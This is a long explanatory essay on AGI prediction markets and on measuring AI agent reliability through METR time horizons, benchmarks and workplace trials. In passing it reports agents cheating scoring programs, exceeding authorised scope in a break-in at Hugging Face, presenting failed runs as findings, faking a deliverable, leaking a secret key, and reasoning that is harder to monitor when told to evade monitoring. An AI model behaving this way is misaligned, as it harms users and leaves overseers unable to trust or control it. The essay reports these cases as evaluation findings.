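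Other markets use different rules. Kalshi, another real-money market, has a question that covers any company, public or private. Under the rule given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count, so Brockman's personal opinion wouldn't qualify. A 2025 Manifold market, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, accepted "statements from key executives" made when the model came out. It resolved to "no", but under a similar rule for Astra, traders could have made a strong case for "yes". The same remark could therefore settle one market and leave another open, even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do.

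Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a Kalshi market that resolves when OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. The title can mislead because it sounds like a question about technology. In April 2026, traders gave a 44% chance of such an announcement before 2030. In June, the market on any company stood at 71% for the same deadline. Some of the difference may reflect two months of news, but including more companies also raises the chance that one of them will make the claim.

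These prices are forecasts of what companies will say. A company might announce AGI early to attract investors, or it might build a system that meets a demanding definition and not announce it because doing so would invite regulation. A trader convinced that Astra is AGI should still bet on "no" if she expects OpenAI to keep avoiding the word.

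## Why a capable agent can still be unreliable

If OpenAI had formally declared Astra to be AGI on 3 September, the declaration would not have changed how often the model made mistakes. Customers could judge the model's reliability from such a declaration only if the definition behind it required reliability and someone had measured it. Brockman and Huang gave no definition in September, and none of the main definitions that others have compared Astra with sets a maximum error rate.

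### What a customer could learn from a declaration

A declaration could still be useful evidence, because OpenAI has presumably watched Astra attempt far more tasks than any outsider has. A confident statement from OpenAI's president might mean that the internal results were good, but how much it means depends on what he would have said if they had been poor. An executive who had seen Astra do advanced mathematics might have called it AGI even if it bought the wrong ticket one time in ten. If so, a traveller couldn't use his remark to judge how reliably Astra books tickets.

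The label can also change how people use an agent. Suppose an agent gets one booking in ten wrong. A traveller who checks each booking before paying and catches nine out of ten mistakes gets a wrong ticket about once in 100 trips. If she reads that AGI has arrived and stops checking, she gets a wrong ticket once in ten trips, although the agent is as accurate as before.

Someone who accepts the AGI label might reply that any AGI would be reliable, because dependability is a large part of what employers pay for. An accountant who does one client's tax return brilliantly but loses the next client's records is not good at accountancy. A true declaration under OpenAI's Charter would therefore imply that the system was dependable, since it would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

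This is largely right about the Charter's definition, but it doesn't make the announcement informative. To know that a system outperforms people at most work, someone must have measured its results on that work, including how often it fails and how badly. A customer could read the error rate from those measurements and would learn nothing more from the announcement, while a customer without them would learn only that someone is confident the system meets the definition.

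A system could also meet the "most work" standard by outperforming people at 60% of all paid work, measured by wages, and still be worse than a travel agent at booking flights. A traveller needs to know how well it books flights.

An agent's success on one step or one attempt is a poor guide to how it will do over a whole job or a whole year, so comparing it with the person who would otherwise do the job takes some arithmetic.

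### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of success, regardless of how the other steps go, the chance of finishing the job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
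| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row is roughly the row above shifted by one column, so to have the same chance of finishing a job ten times as long, an agent must make a tenth as many mistakes per step. The table helps explain why a short demonstration can mislead. An agent with a 99% success rate at each step will usually complete ten steps without a mistake, and an audience could not tell it from an agent that makes a hundredth as many.

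These figures apply only if every mistake is fatal, so they are often too pessimistic. A programming agent that writes a faulty line may see an error message, fix the line and carry on. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs half of them, the chance is about 61%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons why newer models could complete longer tasks.

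An agent can correct a mistake only if it notices the mistake while it can still be undone, so checking just before the agent buys a non-refundable ticket is more useful than checking just after.

The other assumption was that mistakes are independent, but in practice they often occur in clusters. If an agent makes 100 mistakes over 100 jobs of 100 steps each, it fails on 1% of steps. If the mistakes fall at random, about 37 of the jobs will be free of them. If the agent instead misunderstands ten of the jobs and makes ten mistakes in each, the other 90 will be free of them. The rate per step is the same in both cases, so an employer can't work out from that rate alone how many jobs will fail.

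If an agent's mistakes cluster on a few trips, a single traveller may benefit, because more of her trips go smoothly. But clustered mistakes might be a problem for a company that runs a thousand copies of the same agent. When an airline redesigns its checkout page, every copy may buy unwanted insurance on the same afternoon. A thousand human travel agents would be unlikely to all make that mistake at once, and those who noticed it could warn the rest.

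### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that usually succeeds at a task may also be unlikely to succeed every time it repeats it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts, again independently, and makes eight attempts. It is almost certain to succeed at least once, because the chance that it fails all eight times is 0.2^8, or less than one in 300,000. The chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@8 and the chance of eight successes pass^8.

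An agent that can do a task but sometimes fails is both capable and unreliable, and which description matters depends on the job. Mathematicians searching for a proof need only one of eight attempts to work, as long as a program such as Lean can identify it. A traveller who takes eight trips needs all eight tickets to be right.

The gap between the two measures shrinks when an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. The table shows three agents that each succeed on 80% of attempts overall.

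| How the agent reaches 80% | At least one success in eight | Eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt at every task has an 80% chance | Over 99.99% | 17% |
| It always succeeds at 60% of tasks and succeeds half the time at the rest | 99.8% | 60% |
| It always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest | 80% | 80% |

A customer would usually prefer the agent in the bottom row, as long as she can find out which tasks it fails at and do those herself. With the agent in the top row, she has to check everything, because any booking could go wrong.

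Real agents seem to lie between the top and bottom rows. METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how GPT-5 did on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would succeed in all of eight attempts on about 33% of the tasks. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, the figure would be 0.4%.

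Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data for many models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, they found that when a model repeated a task, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao warns that some of this agreement may be artificial, because runs launched together share testing infrastructure and a single fault in it could make them all fail.

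### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
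2. It gives the model the same tasks, with six separate runs at each, and looks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program instead of doing the work. In METR's earlier tests each model made about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. It fits a curve to the results that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The point where it crosses 80% gives the 80% horizon.

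The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The result also doesn't cover most jobs. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and the human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new employees or freelance contractors.

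Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. So a company that gave Mythos 16-hour programming tasks should expect about half to fail. To bring failures down to one in five, it would have to choose tasks less than a fifth as long. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* noted that a new record of this kind would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

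The 16-hour figure is also very uncertain, because METR had few tasks that long and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR put the 50% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses this estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The human completion times for many of the longest tasks are guesses rather than measurements.

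The choice of tasks also affects a model's estimated horizon. After METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of improvement was much more stable, as the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

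ErnestScribbler also found that horizons rise by 28% to 47% if the human times account for people who tried a task and failed. METR's usual method averages only the successful attempts, which makes people look faster than they are.

METR has since tried to measure beyond 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

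Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own admission that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. An agent that breaks a test program can usually fix it and still get full marks. Breaking an airline's website would be expensive even if the agent then fixed it. A long horizon on METR's tasks may therefore reflect an agent's ability to recover from mistakes more than its ability to get things right the first time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also argues that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

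### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of his tasks, or even at one in five, so they would like to know a model's 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant hazard rate, meaning that each extra minute of task length brings the same risk of failure. A model's 50% horizon would then be its half-life, as in radioactive decay. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a task is a series of steps, failure at any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps. The arithmetic is the same as for the 100-step job, with minutes in place of steps.

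His model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Mythos that would be about 5 hours, but METR estimated 3 hours 6 minutes. GPT-5 shows a similar gap. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, but a constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. Mythos and GPT-5 were both less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives would suggest.

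The table extends Ord's model and METR's type of curve to higher success rates for Mythos, assuming that its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | About 5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | About 2 hours 25 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | About 14 minutes | About 4 minutes |

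Both figures in the bottom row are estimates made by extending a formula far beyond the success rates it was fitted to. They differ by more than a factor of three, although both start from 16 hours.

The 99% estimates are also sensitive to the 50% horizon. METR said Mythos's 50% horizon was *at least* 16 hours. If it is actually 24 hours and the 80% horizon stays at 3 hours 6 minutes, Ord's model would raise the 99% horizon to about 21 minutes, but the logistic curve would lower it to less than 2 minutes. The logistic curve has to be flatter to fit the wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, so it reaches 99% only for very short tasks.

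METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If two tasks in every 100 were impossible because of a bug, a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon. The same two tasks would hardly affect a 50% horizon.

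Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is generally a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Both estimates of Mythos's 99% horizon fall in this range, where a smooth curve is least trustworthy.

METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have, since those two have followed very similar trends. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and a 99% horizon of between 4 and 14 minutes. If the 99% horizon doubles every four months, the rate Newsroom America reports for the original chart, later models would take between one and two years to reach a 99% horizon of 3 hours. This is a rough guess based on two uncertain estimates, but it suggests that agents may become dependable at tasks of a given length fairly soon after they can first do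 them, while remaining undependable at the longer tasks that attract headlines.

### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard rate. Zhao quotes him concluding in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Other analysts had found the same pattern in METR's results. This pattern would mean that an agent is most likely to fail early and is fairly safe to leave alone once it has got through the first few hours.

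Zhao shows that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because it compares different tasks and doesn't follow any single task from start to finish. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve unfamiliar websites, where it has a half-life of 1 hour, and half involve ordinary programming, where it has a half-life of 16 hours. The risk of failure is constant within every task, but the agent's overall success rate would be 73% for one-hour tasks, 58% for two-hour tasks and 36% for eight-hour tasks. An agent with the same one-hour result and a single constant hazard rate would complete only 8% of the eight-hour tasks. The mixture makes the risk appear to fall with length because the agent fails nearly all the eight-hour website tasks, so almost all its successes at that length are programming tasks.

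Zhao proves that this problem arises whenever a model's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. A curve like METR's is then compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays the same or rises during each task, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which. Mythos and GPT-5 both meet the condition, since their 80% horizons are less than a fifth of their 50% horizons.

Repeated runs give some evidence of whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, attempting a one-hour task four times is as risky as attempting a similar four-hour task once. The task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that in METR's data it was only 2 to 2.5 times shorter on average. So lengthening a task added more risk than repeating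 a short one, which is consistent with agents becoming more likely to fail as a task goes on.

That would reverse Ord's later conclusion, but the evidence is weak. Zhao's analysis pointed the same way for five leading models in METR's older set of results, but in the newer set the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Another explanation is that the time a task takes a person may be only a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI model, in which case runs of the same task would agree for reasons unrelated to its length. To find out, researchers would have to test an agent on several versions of the same task that differ only in length.

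The answer would affect how people should use agents. If the risk rises as a task goes on, a manager could reduce failures by dividing a long job into short ones and starting the agent afresh for each one. If the risk is constant, dividing the job would help only if somebody checked the work between the parts.

### Measuring reliability directly

All these calculations use only whether a task succeeded or failed, which leaves out much of what people mean by reliability. An agent that fails by stopping to ask for help is more useful than one that fails by deleting a customer's files. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their Princeton University group includes Arvind Narayanan, who wrote with Sayash Kapoor that AGI is not a milestone.

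Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing certify a system by more than its average performance. Researchers studying AI agents borrowed this approach, taking four dimensions of reliability from these industries and dividing them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What a user wants to know | How the study measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Compares results, sequences of actions and costs across repeated runs |
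| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Compares its normal success rate with its rate after tool failures, rearranged data or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | Compares the confidence it states with its actual results |
| Safety | Does it keep to the rules, and how bad is the damage when it doesn't? | An AI model judges each run for broken rules and grades their severity |

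For example, an agent's score for consistency of results on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent.

The researchers measured reliability separately from accuracy because, in a combined score, an agent that solved more tasks could have seemed more reliable even if its remaining failures were as erratic as before. The drawback is that the reliability score alone is not enough for choosing an agent. An agent that bought the wrong ticket every time, in the same way and at the same cost, would score very well on consistency.

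Robustness is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its success rate under the usual ones. If an agent completes 80% of bookings on the usual websites and 60% after an airline reorders the fields on its form, its robustness is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. The same applies to changes in the wording of a request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a user who asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", which shouldn't affect what the agent does.

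The overall score measures predictability by the gap between an agent's stated confidence and the actual outcome. If a booking turns out to be wrong, an agent that said it was 90% sure loses far more points than one that said it was 30% sure. Predictability may be the most useful dimension for a person supervising an agent, because if the stated confidence is reliable, she can let the confident bookings through and check the doubtful ones herself.

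Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because they thought averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare disasters, such as a catastrophe caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Their safety score has some of this weakness too. It multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1, so an agent that did the worst possible damage in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. The researchers therefore advise treating any fall in the safety measures as a hard limit.

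In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had "only yielded small improvements in reliability". Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose clearly, but overall reliability hardly changed. The leading companies' models had similar scores, so switching supplier would not have helped much. Consistency and predictability needed the most urgent work.

This seems to contradict Kwa and colleagues, who named greater reliability as one of the main reasons for longer time horizons, but the two groups were probably describing different things. A model that makes fewer mistakes completes longer tasks, so its horizon grows, and Kwa and colleagues could reasonably call that reliability. Rabanser and colleagues were asking whether a model's behaviour was steady and its failures foreseeable, which needn't improve as mistakes become rarer. The agreement between runs in METR's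 data makes agents look fairly consistent, but many of those tasks may have been so easy or so hard for a given model that it was bound to get the same result every time.

The Princeton study came out before Astra, so it can't show whether Astra is more reliable than its predecessors. It covers only two benchmarks, and its overall score gives consistency, predictability and robustness equal weight, which wouldn't suit every job. A hospital might care most about predictability, while a writer using an agent for ideas might welcome some inconsistency. But the study does show that people can measure reliability without deciding whether a model is AGI.

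Measuring an agent's reliability well takes a lot of testing. An agent that gets 1% of bookings wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 test bookings without a mistake, so a perfect score on 100 tests is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To be 95% confident that it is, a tester needs about 300 bookings in a row with no failures. For a failure rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. Even then, the tests must resemble the bookings customers will make.

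Testing can't practically confirm that a system meets very demanding standards. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours of faultless test flights to confirm. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also model how a system could fail. This is much harder for an AI agent because researchers still can't explain in detail why a language model succeeds at one task and fails at another.

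## What agents do in tests and at work

On three tests that give credit only for finished work, GPT-6 Astra completed between 21% and 43% of the tasks. Some higher figures, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, include credit for unfinished tasks. In real workplaces, agents are doing more of the work, but people still have to check and correct it.

### Three tests of computer work

OpenAI reported the scores in this table itself, using each model's best result at any reasoning-effort setting.

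| Test | Tasks | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long jobs on a desktop computer; OpenAI used only those that work offline | 72.6% | 65.7% | Each part of a task |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work from 55 fields | 59.3% | 53.6% | Not labelled in OpenAI's table |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows that span several business applications | 41.4% | 18.1% | Only a fully correct result |

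*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads a guide, finds the right amounts on messy receipts, matches them to bank records and emails, and looks up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency, which the agent should ask the user about before it submits anything.

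Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent gets partial credit for every checkpoint it passes, but must pass all of them to fully complete a task. In June, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

Astra's 72.6% is more fairly compared with the 54.8% than with the 20.6%, since the first two are both partial scores. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI used a later version of the tasks and left out those that need the internet. Using the 20.6% instead would make agents seem to have become more than three times as good in three months.

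Nobody can work out Astra's completion rate from its partial score either. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score 74% without completing any task. In the June results, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

The agents in the June tests were usually competent at individual actions. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. OpenAI says Astra is better at asking useful questions and at following new instructions without losing the original ones. That would address some of these faults, but a partial score doesn't measure how often Astra now finishes the job.

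*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that covers a wider range of occupations, with more than 1,000 tasks developed alongside over 250 industry experts. Agents work with real Windows and Linux software, and graders compare the agents' files with hidden reference answers, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). In June, agents on average fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

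An undated leaderboard for a later version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives Astra an overall score of 73.1% on 122 public tasks, but Astra fully passed only 42.6% of them. Even the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only 45.9%.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is the strictest of the three. Its tasks are based on patterns in how customers use Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. An agent might have to find a request in an inbox, apply the company's policy to it, and update the customer database and a colleague's calendar. Some of the records it finds are irrelevant or misleading. The public version has 600 tasks, 100 each from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support (*AssetForge*, 2026). The scoring program checks only the final data, and an agent that updates the database correctly but puts the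 meeting on the wrong day scores zero.

The best models scored below 10% on AutomationBench in April, so Astra's 41.4% is a large improvement in five months. But a company that gave it this kind of work unsupervised could expect it to get more than half of the jobs wrong in some way.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that people had paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), an article on a Dutch news site. Astra was third with 20.8%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

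The index has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Professionals took an average of 29 hours per project. An agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and up to 24 hours. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds only if its version is at least as good.

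The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the results from July, shows why somebody has to check an agent's work closely. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, and a client who looked only at that would have thought the job was done. But GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

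The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which would have been cheaper than human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated the newest ones. A company that uses one agent to check another could overestimate its work in the same way.

Part of the rise in scores since 2025 came from better harnesses. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticised each piece of work, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. This is still progress for customers, who can use the same arrangement, but the scores don't measure improvement in the models alone.

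The projects also leave out much of a freelancer's job. Welingelichte Kringen points out that they include no conversations with clients or assignments that last for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. But they warned that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do all the work of a profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

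Agents also did no worse on the projects that took people longer. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so they would poorly predict which freelance jobs an agent can do.

### Agents in the workplace

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested leading models as agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

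Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because a person would still have to find and fix every fault. One of Astra's faults would have been easy to miss. Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which would have been more harmful than submitting nothing, because readers might have believed it.

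The tasks came from a single organisation, and research on AI isn't typical office work. But the agents had to find background information and use judgement, which many benchmarks don't test because it is hard to score. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round met Epoch's standard for employees.

OpenAI's experience with its own agents was better, but its staff were still closely involved. In September it announced it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' *successful* tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range needed human intervention. If the agents succeeded on 60% of all such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without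 help. An intervention might be a one-line answer to a question or an hour spent rescuing the project, so the figure doesn't show how much labour the agents saved.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two case studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both models came before Astra. The authors might also have preferred their own approach, although few people could have known the questions better.

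Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both figures applied to the same team, it would do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release.

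The extra code may be waiting for people to review it, or much of it may not be worth releasing. Some of it could also have made each release bigger or better, which a count of releases wouldn't measure. MIT Sloan published its article the day before Astra came out, so the findings don't show what Astra has changed. They do suggest that a company can't use the increase in its agents' work to predict the increase in its output.

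### Staying within instructions

An agent can get the right result and still do something it had no permission to do. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight under £200, and the agent books one by logging in to her employer's account and using the company discount without permission. The flight meets her request, but she might lose her job over the discount.

METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and thought OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how their security evaluation scored them. This was related to their task, but nobody had authorised the way they did it. Making such agents more skilled wouldn't solve the problem, because a more skilled agent can get into more systems.

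OpenAI says it trained Astra to respect the limits of a task and built a new test in response to the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible security task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

OpenAI also tested the models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions, the rates fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. Sol's large drop suggests that a company can make an existing agent considerably safer by limiting what it can do.

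These are OpenAI's own results, and a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were instructed to evade monitoring. This could make it harder for OpenAI to notice when Astra is about to break a rule.

The improvement may not last from one model to the next. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but a customer can't assume that an update will follow instructions as well as the model it replaces.

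Agents can also do harm through carelessness. In the June tests of OSWorld 2.0, one agent put a project's code on a shared site as instructed but included a secret access key from the project's files. Another noticed that the computer was almost out of storage and then filled it with audio files. Both were trying to do what the user had asked, and a score for task completion might not have reflected either problem.

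### When an agent is good enough to use

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month. An agent reads each one, matches it to an order and prepares the payment. It gets 95% right, so 50 are wrong. A clerk checks them all before the company pays and catches 90% of the errors, or 45, but misses the other five.

Whether the five missed errors are acceptable depends on what they cost. If the clerk did all the work herself, at £2 per invoice, the company would pay £2,000 a month. With the agent, it pays 20p per invoice for the agent and 30p for the clerk's checks, or £500 in total, plus £90 to correct the 45 errors she catches. This saves about £1,400 a month before counting the five missed errors, so the company still saves money if those errors cost less than about £280 each on average.

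| What an uncaught error does | Cost of one | Cost of five | Is the agent worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an expense in the wrong category, which the accountant fixes later | £10 | £50 | Yes |
| Overpays a regular supplier, who returns the money after a few phone calls | £60 | £300 | Yes |
| Sends £3,000 to the wrong account, and the company can't get it back | £3,000 | £15,000 | No |

The calculation leaves out the mistakes the clerk would make if she did the work herself. Counting them would strengthen the case for the agent.

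Even in the last case, the company could use the agent for part of the work. Suppose 300 of the invoices are for more than £200. The clerk handles those herself, and the payment software blocks the agent from sending more than £200 at a time. The agent is no more accurate than before, so it gets 35 of the other 700 wrong, and the clerk misses three or four of those. The monthly saving falls to about £990, but that is still more than the company could lose from four errors, which is at most £800 even if it never recovers any of the money.

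The result also depends on how many errors the checks catch. If the clerk gets tired and catches only half the errors, 25 get through instead of five. The same could happen if the company replaced her with an AI checker that tended to misread the same invoices as the agent.

Checks on the amounts wouldn't catch every error either. An agent that can't match an invoice to a supplier might change the supplier's bank details in the company's records to match those on the invoice. The amount would be correct, so the clerk might approve the payment. To prevent this, the company needs to block the agent from editing bank details.

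A manager can estimate all these quantities from a trial on the company's own invoices.

### How quickly supervision could shrink

Optimists reply that today's failure rates will soon be out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, and the Center for AI Safety says it has been doubling every three months. That pace can't last long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%. But even if progress slows a great deal, agents could succeed at most of the index's projects within a year or two.

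Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks it is "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes telling it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a service for sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Most benchmarks test for far less initiative than this, but the more important test is whether the business earns the money.

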